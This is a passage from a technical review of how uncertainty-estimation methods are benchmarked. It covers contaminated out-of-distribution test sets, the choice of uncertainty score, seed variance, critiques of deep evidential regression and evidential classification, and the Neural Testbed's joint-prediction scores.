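An out-of-distribution test set can also contain in-distribution images by mistake. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf et al., 2023) found that in some of the sets researchers commonly use with ImageNet, more than half of the images show an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These objects are easy to overlook because a photo labelled "kitchen" may also show a toaster, which is an ImageNet class.

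If half the images in an out-of-distribution test set show objects from ImageNet classes and otherwise look like ImageNet photos, even a perfect detector will score them like ImageNet photos. It will give every image in the truly out-of-distribution half a higher uncertainty score than any ImageNet photo, so its AUROC will be the average of 0.5 and 1, or 0.75. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet photos, it will also accept 95% of the mislabelled half. Accepting those images is correct, but the benchmark counts them as errors, which gives a false positive rate of 47.5%.

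Contamination can change the ranking because it can lower some methods' scores more than others'. Suppose the familiar objects, here toasters, appear in cluttered scenes, and a rival detector tends to classify cluttered images as foreign. Its AUROC is only 0.9 on the truly foreign images, but 0.8 on the toasters, which it wrongly treats as foreign. Its average is 0.85, which is higher than the perfect detector's.

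Bitterwolf and colleagues compared detectors' error rates before and after removing such images, and concluded that the images heavily distort the evaluation. Their replacement, NINCO, is a hand-checked set of 64 classes that the *probly* benchmark later used. ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 images from 637 classes, is also hand-curated, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

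Even correctly labeled out-of-distribution sets differ in difficulty. The same 2025 paper describes ImageNet-O as a set of images that models consistently misclassify with high confidence, so any score that relies on low confidence is at a disadvantage on it. In the ImageNet experiments of Hofman and colleagues, Laplace with mutual information had an AUROC of 0.789 on ImageNet-O and 0.994 on SVHN. SVHN contains images of house numbers, which are so unlike ImageNet photos that methods have almost no room to improve on it.

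An out-of-distribution test set made by altering familiar images can also mislead. A method that does well on blurred photos of dogs may have learned to detect blur, which doesn't help with a sharp photo of an unknown animal.

### Which number to take from the model

The choice of score can matter far more than the choice of method. With ImageNet as the training set and SVHN as the out-of-distribution set, Hofman and colleagues found that dropout had an AUROC of 0.969 with mutual information and 0.580 with the squared difference, using the same network and the same kind of predictions.

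The number of classes may explain part of this gap. Suppose two predictions for a house number each spread their probability evenly over 100 classes, with no class in common. Their mutual information is 0.69 nats, but their squared difference is only 0.005 because each probability is only 0.01. If two predictions for a familiar photo instead give "dog" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 and "cat" the rest, the mutual information is 0.06 nats and the squared difference is 0.045. The house number is therefore more uncertain than the familiar photo by mutual information, but less uncertain by squared difference.

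Mutual information was the best of the three scores in every detection test in the study. That doesn't make it the best in general. Wang and colleagues, who computed six scores from shared predictions, included a "label-wise variance" that is algebraically the same as the squared difference. Averaged over six kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10, the two scores change places depending on the foreign set, as Wang and colleagues report:

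| Foreign set | Mutual information | Label-wise variance |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.766 | 0.769 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.864 | 0.847 |

On SVHN, mutual information had the lowest average of all six scores. The difference between the highest and lowest entropy in a credal set also ranked inconsistently. It had the second-highest average on Fashion-MNIST but came last in both tests on ship photos. This score had given the credal wrapper its advantage over a deep ensemble of the same networks in the *probly* benchmark on ImageNet.

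The best score also changes with the task. For withholding doubtful predictions, Hofman and colleagues prove that inputs should be ranked by total uncertainty, computed with the same loss that the task uses. They measure the average loss on the retained inputs at every possible number of retained inputs, then average those averages. With three inputs, the one retained first counts in all three averages, for a total weight of 1 + ½ + ⅓, or 1.83, while the others get 0.83 and 0.33. Inputs should therefore be retained in order of expected loss, lowest first, and total uncertainty measures that expected loss.

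They checked this with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicts forest types. When loss was measured by wrong answers, it averaged 0.204 with total uncertainty under zero-one loss and 0.234 with total entropy. Mutual information had a loss of 0.276, the highest of the nine scores they tried, although it was their best score for detection. In active learning, where the model chooses which examples people should label next, the epistemic zero-one score worked best. Their explanation is that a new label helps most when plausible models predict different answers, and adds little when the models differ only in the confidence they assign to the same answer.

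When classes have a natural order, such as credit ratings from poor to excellent, entropy ignores how far apart the likely classes are. With four ratings, a forecast split evenly between the two middle ones has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does one split evenly between the lowest and the highest. Variance separates the two forecasts, at 0.25 and 2.25 if the ratings are numbered from 1 to 4. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, propose scores that take the order into account and test them on 23 data sets. Their scores were significantly better than standard ones at finding errors but only competitive at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. This makes sense because the distance between two ratings affects how serious a mistake is but has little to do with where the input came from.

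### Nineteen methods on thirteen tasks

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) provides the broadest evidence about tasks. They reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on 13 tasks, using CIFAR-10 and, for all but one method, ImageNet. For each method on ImageNet, they started from the same kind of pretrained 50-layer network and trained it for 50 passes through the data. They tuned each method and ran its best settings with five seeds. For the detection task, the out-of-distribution images were mildly corrupted ImageNet photos, at level two of five.

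They then asked whether a method that does well on one task also does well on others. The table shows the Pearson correlations between detection performance and performance on other tasks, across all methods and scores. Rank correlations were similar.

| Other measure | Correlation with detection |
|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.24 |
| Matching the disagreement among human labellers | 0.21 |
| Accuracy | −0.14 |
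| Giving wrong predictions higher uncertainty than right ones | −0.25 |
| Accuracy after withholding doubtful predictions | −0.27 |

All of these correlations are weak, so a method's place in a detection ranking barely predicts its place in the others. Some other tasks were strongly correlated. For example, the correlation between finding errors and matching human disagreement was 0.76. Accuracy after withholding had a correlation of 0.82 with plain accuracy, so it mostly measures how good the classifier is.

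The high rank correlations between aleatoric and epistemic estimates from the same method also come from this benchmark. On ImageNet, they ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two scores from different methods, the Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary network's entropy. The high correlations therefore come mainly from the formulas and methods rather than the images.

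In such cases, the label "epistemic" is little help in predicting how a score will rank images, and it doesn't guarantee good out-of-distribution detection. For methods with several predictions per image, the benchmark tried up to 14 ways of turning them into one score and reported the best result. A shallow ensemble, which has one shared network body and several output layers, was the best of these methods at detection when it used its best score, but no better than an ordinary single network when it used mutual information.

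Reporting the best of 14 scores shows what a method could achieve, but it favours methods that offer many scores over those that offer one. A user without out-of-distribution test images would also not know which of the 14 to pick.

### Outlier data in training and tuning

The Mahalanobis method came first in that detection test, but it had the advantage of being the only method trained on the same task, separating clean ImageNet photos from photos with level-two corruptions. When Mucsányi and colleagues changed the test to level-three corruptions, it lost its lead. Deep deterministic uncertainty, which also relies on how unusual an image's features are but had no such training, came last with an AUROC of 0.675.

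Tuning a detector on a few out-of-distribution inputs can help, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. Each input is a single number, and the out-of-distribution inputs have a mean of 2, higher than that of the in-distribution inputs. Flagging only large numbers gives an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.86 for flagging numbers far from zero in either direction. A researcher who has seen a few out-of-distribution inputs could pick the better rule. But if the out-of-distribution inputs in actual use have a mean of −2, the tuned detector's AUROC falls to 0.08, while the untuned one's stays at 0.86.

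Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier itself on foreign images, raises the same issue. So does using detection scores to choose any setting, such as when to stop training, even if the network never trains on a foreign image. The library *Torch-Uncertainty* saves a separate copy of the network for each validation measure, because the best network on one measure may not be the best on another. This is convenient for users who care about one measure, but in a comparison, a table row that takes its AUROC from one copy and its calibration from another describes two different networks.

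Using outlier data is sensible when the user can foresee what kinds of foreign input will occur. For example, a clinic that sometimes receives knee photos by mistake should use knee photos as outlier examples when training its retina system. But the resulting AUROC measures how well the system recognises a known kind of foreign input, which is easier than recognising a kind it has never seen. A fair comparison would give all methods the same outlier data or none, and test them on a kind of foreign input that wasn't used to tune any of them.

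### Networks, seeds and samples

The ranking of methods on small images is a poor predictor of their ranking on large ones. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation below 0.5 for nine of the 13 tasks. The experiments used different networks as well as different images, so either difference could explain the low correlations.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) partly separates the effect of the model from that of the data set. It tests how well uncertainty scores identify the mistakes of models that must find the right place on a computer screen. Across all pairs of settings with open-weight models, the rankings of scores had an average correlation of 0.705. The rankings agreed most when only the data set changed. For models available only through a company's interface, rankings transferred less well and depended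 on the vendor. These results concern errors rather than out-of-distribution inputs, but they suggest that researchers should be at least as careful about generalising to a new model as to a new data set.

Even with the same network design, data and score, the random seed can change the order. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) found that a model that looks better with one seed may do significantly worse with another, and objects that benchmarks often rely on a single run or an average of fewer than ten. That study measured ordinary performance, such as accuracy. For uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues report the standard deviation of the detection AUROC over three seeds:

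| Method | Near foreign sets | Far foreign sets |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.008 | 0.022 |
| SubEnsemble | 0.029 | 0.023 |

The deep ensemble is very stable, presumably because averaging several networks cancels much of the randomness. SubEnsemble is not. If it were truly better than dropout by 0.02 on the far sets, a comparison with one run of each would still put dropout ahead about 24% of the time. With five runs of each, this falls to about 6%. (Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so these percentages are rough too.)

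The overall ranking varies less between seeds than one might expect from these figures. The rankings from two seeds had an average correlation of 0.91 on both near and far sets. With ten methods, that correlation could result from one method moving three places and two neighbouring methods swapping. A single seed is therefore usually enough to tell good methods from bad ones, but not to identify the best of the top three.

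The number of predictions per input also matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared rankings of inputs based on a few predictions with the ranking based on the full set. About 5% of input pairs were in a different order with five networks from an ensemble of ten, and about 11% with five dropout passes. Dropout needed 50 passes to get below 5%. Comparing the two methods at five predictions each therefore adds more noise to dropout's scores. Extra dropout passes need no extra training, so there is little reason to limit them to the size of the ensemble.

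### What a comparison has to fix and report

To compare the methods themselves, researchers should use the same network design and training data for each one and report its accuracy. They should also choose the score before looking at the test results, or report the results for every score they tried. In the November 2026 paper on *probly*, Hofman and colleagues note that most earlier benchmarks covered only one way of representing uncertainty, such as distributions or credal sets. Readers of such a benchmark can't tell whether another summary of the same predictions would have changed the ranking.

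A paper should report results separately for each out-of-distribution data set, after checking the images for classes that also appear in the training data. An average would have hidden the fact that the ensemble and Laplace swap ranks between data sets. The paper should also state which out-of-distribution data, if any, influenced training, settings or the choice of when to stop training.

With too few runs, a statistical test cannot find a significant difference between scores. Wang and colleagues ran every configuration ten times and compared scores in pairs with a signed-rank test, which checks whether one score beats the other consistently across runs. With three runs, even a score that wins every time has a p-value of 0.125, because that happens by chance one time in eight. Getting below the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least five runs.

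In these results, the ensemble and Laplace both beat dropout on all three foreign sets, but which of the two is better depends on the score and the foreign images. More runs would make each AUROC estimate more precise, but they would not produce a single winner.

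## Evidential models under both kinds of evidence

Evidential models looked good in toy plots and out-of-distribution tests, and several groups later worked out what the models' training losses determine. The best-documented case is *Deep Evidential Regression*, which presented a network that estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for numerical outputs in a single pass.

### Four outputs per input

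An ordinary regression network with a noise estimate outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². Deep evidential regression treats both as unknown and outputs a distribution over them, the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which has four parameters:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

μ ~ Gaussian with mean γ and variance σ²/ν

The prediction is γ. The two uncertainties, as variances, are

aleatoric = β / (α − 1)

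epistemic = β / (ν(α − 1))

so the epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by ν. The reasoning is that someone who averages ν labels with noise variance σ² knows the mean with variance σ²/ν. The paper therefore calls ν a number of "virtual observations". An output of ν = 4 means the network is as sure of the mean as if it had averaged four labels at that input. But nobody counts real labels at any point, so the network has to learn ν from the loss.

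Averaging the Gaussian over the four-parameter distribution gives a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. It is centred on γ, has 2α degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails), and has the squared width

w² = β(1 + ν) / (να)

The loss for a label y is the negative log-likelihood under this distribution plus a regulariser:

loss = −log p(y) + λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α)

The regulariser penalises evidence, 2ν + α, in proportion to the error of the prediction. Its weight λ is set by hand.

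### The original case

The toy plot used the cubic data, with training inputs in [−4, 4] and predictions shown on [−6, 6]. With the regulariser, the epistemic band was narrow inside the training interval and grew outside it. The paper describes the aleatoric estimates inside the interval as accurate.

On nine standard regression data sets, the method had the best average log-likelihood on seven and was within 0.02 of the best on the other two. It also ran about three to four times as fast as dropout or an ensemble with five samples each.

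In the large experiment, networks trained on over 27,000 photos of rooms estimated the distance to every point in an image. The calibration error, the gap between stated and observed confidence, was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. For the out-of-distribution test, Amini and colleagues ran the same networks on outdoor driving scenes from the ApolloScape dataset and compared the average entropy per image. Entropy was clearly higher on the driving scenes, and they judged the evidential network's separation to be on par with that of the other methods.

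In a published reply to reviewers, they agreed that nothing ensures high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and pointed to their empirical results instead.

The band outside the training interval also depended on λ, shrinking to zero at small values and inflating at large ones. The paper's supplement calls λ = 0.01 "a good choice for this problem" and gives it as the setting for the cubic experiments. The setting for the room photos was 0.1. The paper lists tuning this coefficient as one of the method's main limitations.

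There are no labels at x = 6, so neither term of the loss applies there. The band beyond the data comes from the network extrapolating the trends in ν, α and β that it learned between −4 and 4.

### Different splits with the same likelihood

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, pointed out that the likelihood can't determine all four outputs. The likelihood is a Student-t distribution, which has three parameters (centre, width and degrees of freedom). The outputs ν and β affect only the width, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

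When α = 3 and β(1 + ν)/ν = 20, all the rows below describe the same Student-t distribution, with a total variance of 10.

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 0.198 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

Each label has the same likelihood in all four rows. The good log-likelihoods on the nine data sets are therefore evidence that the total uncertainty was reasonable, but not evidence about how it was split. This is the same problem as with the two predictors that had the same score, except that here one network can produce every version.

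The regulariser does distinguish the rows, but unhelpfully, because it shrinks as ν shrinks, whatever the data. As long as the labels are noisy, predictions have errors, so the loss decreases down the rows. It approaches its lowest value as ν goes to zero and all the noise counts as epistemic, even with unlimited training data. A network that fully minimised this loss would get the split completely wrong, so any sensible split has to come from training that stops short of the minimum.

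### Why the plot still looked right

To see what training does instead, Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic experiment 50 times with different starting weights. They used 1,000 points, noise of standard deviation 3 and the original λ of 0.01. Epistemic uncertainty was again high outside the training interval, with some variation between runs.

Meinert and colleagues then tracked the outputs through training. The regulariser pushes ν down at a rate proportional to the current error at that input, so ν falls fastest where the network is still far from the curve. The final value of ν depended mostly on errors in the earliest passes through the data. They conclude that the epistemic estimate actually measures how quickly the network learned each part of the curve.

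The regulariser lowers ν where errors are large, which probably makes the plot look better for a cubic. The curve is at 0 in the middle of the data and at ±64 at the ends, so a network that starts out predicting values near zero has its largest early errors at the ends. If ν is lowest there and the network continues the trend, the uncertainty band widens beyond the data. If the curve were hardest to fit in the middle, the regulariser would not lower ν towards the edges in this way.

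The speed of learning is somewhat informative about uncertainty, since networks often learn slowly where data are scarce or the function is complicated. But its numerical value can't be interpreted as a standard deviation. The signal also survives training only because of the particular form of the loss. When Meinert and colleagues added a similar penalty on ν to other likelihoods, optimisers drove ν to practically zero almost at once. In deep evidential regression, ν is tied to α and β through the width, so it falls more slowly and still differs between inputs.

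The aleatoric estimate was much too low. It peaked at about 0.7 inside the training interval, although the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The width w of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, so the network captured the noise but misclassified most of it as epistemic uncertainty.

By a rough calculation from the reported values, the epistemic estimate is about ten times too large in the middle of the interval, where the plot is supposed to show confidence. With w = 3, α = 2 and an aleatoric standard deviation of 0.7, the formulas give ν ≈ 0.03 and an epistemic standard deviation of about 4. But about 60 of the 1,000 training points lie within a quarter of a unit of any input in this region, and simply averaging their labels would locate the curve to within about 0.4.

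A reader would hardly notice, because the cubic is so steep that a band of ±3 of these standard deviations takes up only about 6% of the plot's height.

### An ordinary noise estimate that detects driving scenes

Meinert and colleagues also repeated the experiment on room photos with the original training and testing scripts, changing only which quantity counted as epistemic uncertainty. The original estimate was nearly the same as w, the width that fits the noise in the toy problem.

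They then trained a network that outputs only a mean and a variance, with no distribution over them and nothing meant to represent epistemic uncertainty. Its standard deviation also separated rooms from driving scenes. Between 26,000 and 45,000 training steps, the network became less well calibrated but better at separating the two.

Their explanation, which they call speculative for data this complex, is that the predicted width tends to be far too large where the model is wrong. If the real noise is small, this excess makes up most of the width, so a large width can signal that the model is wrong. The driving scenes therefore can't show that a network has learned epistemic uncertainty, because a network that doesn't estimate it can detect them too.

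### A reference made by retraining

The loss may not determine the split, but that alone doesn't show how far trained networks end up from a sensible answer. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, built a reference for measuring this. They drew many training sets of the same size from a known distribution, trained an ordinary network on each and recorded the predictions at every input. The spread of those predictions shows how much they depend on the training set.

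They don't present this reference distribution as ground truth, since it depends on the network, the loss and the optimiser. A Bayesian could also object that it is based on data sets the learner might have seen, when beliefs should depend on the one it did see. Still, an evidential network is supposed to express uncertainty about the same kind of prediction, so a large mismatch between the two needs explaining.

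Their main test was a yes-or-no problem with one input x between 0 and 0.5, where the probability of "yes" was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The reference came from 100 resampled training sets. They trained evidential networks on 100, 500 and 1,000 points with two kinds of loss. The "outer" loss scores each candidate probability and then averages the scores, while the "inner" loss, like that of deep evidential regression, averages the candidates and then scores the result.

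With the outer loss and no regulariser, the networks' bands collapsed towards zero width, as Bengs and colleagues' results on convex losses would suggest. Adding a regulariser that rewards spread widened the bands, but not to the width of the reference, and the mismatch was worst where there were no data. Jürgens and colleagues tried six regulariser weights from 0 to 0.5, and none brought the evidential distribution close to the reference.

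With the inner loss, 40 networks trained on the same 1,000 points, differing only in their starting weights, learned widely varying parameters. Regularisation reduced the variation a good deal. This makes the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty more repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

They repeated the experiment on the cubic data. The mean curves matched the reference very well, but the epistemic uncertainty did not. This run used the same spread-rewarding regulariser as the yes-or-no problem, not the one from *Deep Evidential Regression*, so it tests the general approach more than that exact method.

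Jürgens and colleagues explain the regulariser as a limit on certainty. Minimising a loss plus λ times a penalty is equivalent to minimising the loss while keeping the penalty below a limit set by λ. When the penalty measures distance from a vague distribution, this limit fixes how much certainty the network can express over all the training points together. The network can move uncertainty from one input to another, but the total doesn't depend on how much it has learned. Their theorem shows only that, for any data source, some λ and some input give a mismatch. Another λ might still happen to fit, though their experiments make that look unlikely.

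Such a network can do well at out-of-distribution detection because AUROC depends only on how the network ranks the inputs, and it can rank them sensibly under a budget of any size.

### Evidence that does not accumulate

For classification, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly what many evidential losses aim for. They first showed that several losses with different names and motivations are equivalent. They then proved that, for a wide class of these, the best possible output at input x is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

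1 + p(class | x) / λ

for each class. The number of training examples does not appear. With ten classes and λ = 0.1, the parameters add up to 20, and with λ = 0.0001 they add up to 10,010, whether the network trained on a thousand images or a million.

This extends the calculation for a single coin, where the penalty fixed the width of the answer regardless of the number of tosses. Shen and colleagues also report an error in the proofs in Bengs and colleagues' 2022 paper, which took the entropy of a point mass to be 0 instead of minus infinity. They prove their own theorem by a different argument and reach the same practical conclusion, that the uncertainty doesn't vanish with more data.

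Trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. Shen and colleagues varied the size of the training set and measured the epistemic estimate, average mutual information, on held-out images. Accuracy rose with more data, but the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with λ, although the randomness of the labels does not depend on a training setting.

Out-of-distribution tests don't penalise any of this. On CIFAR-10, with four out-of-distribution datasets, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 always improved the average AUROC. A researcher who tuned λ for detection would therefore choose 0.0001, at which the network treats a familiar image as if it had seen 10,000 labels for that image.

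The exact loss also mattered little. When Shen and colleagues replaced the evidential losses with a plain squared error that pushes the outputs towards a large total on training images, detection was about as good. They conclude that these methods are better understood as detectors that learn to give large outputs on familiar inputs, similar to existing energy-based detectors.

### Proposed repairs

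Their own fix, "bootstrap distillation", trains 100 ordinary networks, each on a random 80% of the data, and then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. This requires training many networks, which evidential models were meant to avoid, but prediction still takes only one pass. The evidential network's epistemic uncertainty did shrink as the training set grew.

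The table compares AUROCs on CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the score. The first three methods learn from labels alone, and the other three learn from the predictions of an ensemble, a dropout network or the bootstrap networks.

| Method | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 0.975 | 0.874 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.962 | 0.863 |
| Posterior network | 0.944 | 0.863 |
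| Ensemble distillation | 0.958 | 0.890 |
| Dropout distillation | 0.891 | 0.839 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.972 | 0.896 |

On SVHN, belief matching, whose uncertainty ignores the amount of data, is level with bootstrap distillation, whose uncertainty responds to it. On TinyImageNet, the bootstrap version leads by 0.022. Anyone who saw only the SVHN column would have no reason to pay for 100 networks. (Evidential deep learning and the posterior network are the two methods that did worse than a single network in the *probly* benchmark, so high scores don't carry over to every setting either.)

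Most repairs for regression have kept the four outputs and changed other parts of the method. Meinert and colleagues suggested reading w as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as a relative epistemic signal, and dividing the error in the regulariser by w. They tested the second change on a flat line with one narrow spike, where the noise variance was 100 times higher to the right of the spike than to the left. With the original regulariser, the epistemic estimate was lopsided because the noise affected it, and a modified loss made it symmetric. On the room photos, however, 1/√ν was less useful than the original estimate. Meinert and colleagues say they can't fix the underlying problem.

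*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* addresses a different fault. When α is close to 1, the function that keeps α above 1 becomes almost flat, so the network hardly learns from that example. The paper adds a term that keeps pushing α up in proportion to the error. This term can restart learning, but it contains neither ν nor β, so it doesn't change the trade-off between them. The evidence again includes the cubic plot. *EviDep* (2026), which estimates the severity of depression from audio and video, describes a related fix by Wu and colleagues (2024) and builds on the same four outputs.

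Some users of the method rely on the original regulariser to solve this problem. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle physics paper, notes that the likelihood has three effective parameters for four outputs and adds the regulariser to deal with this. The regulariser does select among outputs with the same likelihood, but by favouring small ν at every input where the prediction has an error.

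*ConfEviSurrogate* (2025) combines deep evidential regression with conformal calibration, which adjusts intervals until they cover a chosen share of held-out outcomes. This is an improvement for someone who only needs intervals that contain the outcome 90% of the time on familiar inputs. But coverage depends on the whole interval, so it doesn't measure whether the model correctly divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

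*ELECTRIC* (2026), a paper on reconstructing CT scans, describes a more fundamental change. It treats the usual four outputs as working quantities that need checking against errors, not as an exact posterior. It also sketches an alternative in which the network predicts the size n, mean and spread of an imaginary local data set. Bayes' rule then combines these with a fixed prior to give the four parameters.

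Three outputs can match three parameters of the Student-t distribution, so this could remove the tie between ν and β. It would not necessarily make n meaningful, because n also sets the degrees of freedom under the standard update. A network trained on the Student-t likelihood would therefore learn n from how heavy the tails of the noise are rather than from how many training points lie nearby. Jürgens and colleagues found the same difficulty for count data, where the likelihood determines every parameter, but the values are whichever ones best fit the counts.

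The critique has become standard in some of the literature. *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder* (2026) opens by saying that giving an output a probabilistic meaning doesn't ensure that the loss can identify it. But *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, a review from the same year, still introduces evidential learning as a way to estimate both uncertainties in one pass. Meinert and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that a useful ranking may be enough if high uncertainty only triggers a handover to a person, and that a method that needs one network and no foreign data is still valuable.

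### Which check found which flaw

| Flaw | Why the cubic plot missed it | Why the detection test missed it | What found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likelihood leaves ν and β open | A plot shows one trained result, not the alternatives that fit equally well | Any split that orders the images well can succeed | Algebra on the loss |
| Noise counted as epistemic | The vertical axis makes both bands look narrow inside the data | An ordinary noise estimate also separates the images | Comparison with the known noise |
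| Uncertainty does not shrink with more data | One training set of one size | One training set of one size | A theorem, and retraining on sets of different sizes |
| λ sets the size of the uncertainty | The plot used a λ that gave a sensible band | AUROC ignores size | Repeating the experiment with other values of λ |

Only the first of these flaws had to be found by looking at the equations. The cubic data could have exposed the other three, because whoever generates the data knows the noise and can produce any number of points. For the second flaw, printing the estimated noise next to the true value of 3 would have been enough. More out-of-distribution data sets would not have helped to find it, because their noise levels are unknown.

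## Synthetic generators, repeated human labels and decision tasks

Synthetic data come from a known random process, so researchers can compute the correct probabilities and test whether a method's uncertainty is right rather than merely plausible. For real photos, labels from many people provide partial information about these probabilities. Scored decision tasks, such as choosing which predictions to withhold, measure how useful an uncertainty estimate is, but the correct uncertainty remains unknown.

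### Random problems instead of one curve

An exact posterior can score worse than a poor approximation on a single toy curve, as it did in Yao and colleagues' comparison, because the curve may happen to suit a band that is too narrow. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) reduces this risk by drawing many problems from a known process and averaging the scores.

Each problem starts with a network that has two hidden layers of 50 rectified linear units and random weights. It takes two numbers as input and outputs scores for two classes. The testbed divides these scores by a temperature of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 before turning them into probabilities, and a higher temperature makes the labels noisier. The inputs come from a standard Gaussian, and each label is a random draw from the network's probabilities. A method trains on between 1 and 1,000 examples, then predicts labels for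 new inputs from the same Gaussian. There are ten problems for each combination of temperature and training size, or 210 in all.

In this design, the correct prior is the distribution from which the testbed draws its networks, so each training set has one correct posterior, which has the best expected score. This posterior is too hard to compute here, but the average scores still show which methods predict more like it. The design assumes that random networks resemble the problems people want to solve.

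### Scoring ten predictions together

The testbed scores predictions for one input at a time and for ten inputs together. A joint prediction gives a probability to every combination of labels. For an ensemble of M networks, it is

p(y₁, …, y₁₀) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y₁ | x₁) · … · pₘ(y₁₀ | x₁₀)

Averaging the networks' probabilities before multiplying them across inputs gives a different joint probability from multiplying first. Suppose one network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 at two nearby inputs, and another gives it 0.1 at both. The average is 0.5 at each input, and multiplying the averages gives two "yes" labels a probability of 0.25, as if the labels were independent. Multiplying within each network first gives (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41. A "yes" at one input then raises the probability of "yes" at the other from 0.5 to 0.82, because it suggests that the first network is right.

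The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of the observed labels to the method's probability for them. Its average over many draws estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions, so lower is better. By the chain rule of probability, a joint score is the sum of a score for the first label, a score for the second label given the first, and so on. A method therefore does well if its predictions change sensibly once some of the labels are known. Predictors A and B had the same score on single labels but differ in how their predictions change when other labels are known.

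A joint score still doesn't determine the whole distribution over candidate probabilities θ. With two labels for the same input, the probability of two "yes" labels is the average of θ², so the score depends only on the mean and variance of θ. Each further label makes the score depend on one more moment of θ.

### Alike on one prediction, different on ten

Osband and colleagues tuned every method on the testbed itself, with the following average results.

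| Method | Accuracy | Score on one input | Score on ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

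The methods are nearly tied on single inputs. On ten inputs, the first four are still nearly tied, but the other three score 19% to 31% lower than the single network.

A single network treats labels as independent, so its score on ten inputs should be about ten times its score on one. The actual ratio is 10.6, and the difference is presumably due to sampling error. The deep ensemble's ratio is also 10.6, so the disagreement between its networks added almost no information about how the labels depend on one another. The ratio for Langevin sampling is 7.8.

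The ensemble with prior functions adds a fixed random network to the output of each trained network. Training makes each sum fit the data, but the fixed networks can keep the sums different from one another where there are no data. Adding them helped most with small training sets. Langevin sampling approaches the exact posterior as computation increases, so it should rank first if the test works, and it did. It needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods, even on these small problems.

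### From joint predictions to decisions

Joint predictions matter for decisions because they show what a person could learn by trying something. Suppose a player has 100 tosses and wants as many heads as possible. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to be double-headed or double-tailed. Always tossing the fair coin gives 50 heads on average. A better plan is to toss the unknown coin once, then stay with it after heads or switch after tails. This gives 100 heads half the time and an average of 49.5 otherwise, averaging 74.75 overall. Both coins have a 0.5 chance of heads on the next toss, so predictions for single tosses can't reveal the better plan.

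Osband and colleagues built a larger version with 1,000 options, each described by 50 numbers, and used a random network to set each option's chance of a reward. At each of 50,000 steps, a method drew one model from its approximate posterior and chose the option that looked best under that model. They measured regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Regret was highly correlated with scores on ten inputs in the two-dimensional testbed, but had no significant correlation with scores on one input. Langevin sampling was too slow to include, so the correlation is based on only six methods.

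A companion paper, *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), proves that a method can have a small expected loss on single predictions and still make decisions no better than random guessing. It also proves that a small expected loss on joint predictions guarantees nearly optimal decisions, provided the joint predictions cover all the labels that affect the reward.

The same paper scores joint predictions on ImageNet. Randomly chosen photos are so unrelated that a test might need to score a very large number of them together to distinguish between methods, so the researchers used a special scheme to choose the inputs. Adding a small network, called an epinet, to an ordinary image network made its joint predictions better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks, and hardly changed its predictions for single images.

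The testbed results also held up when Osband and colleagues varied the type and number of hidden units in the random networks. Results on ten inputs stayed highly correlated across these versions, but results on one input were sometimes negatively correlated. All the versions were still random networks much like the ones being trained, so this is limited evidence about other kinds of problem.

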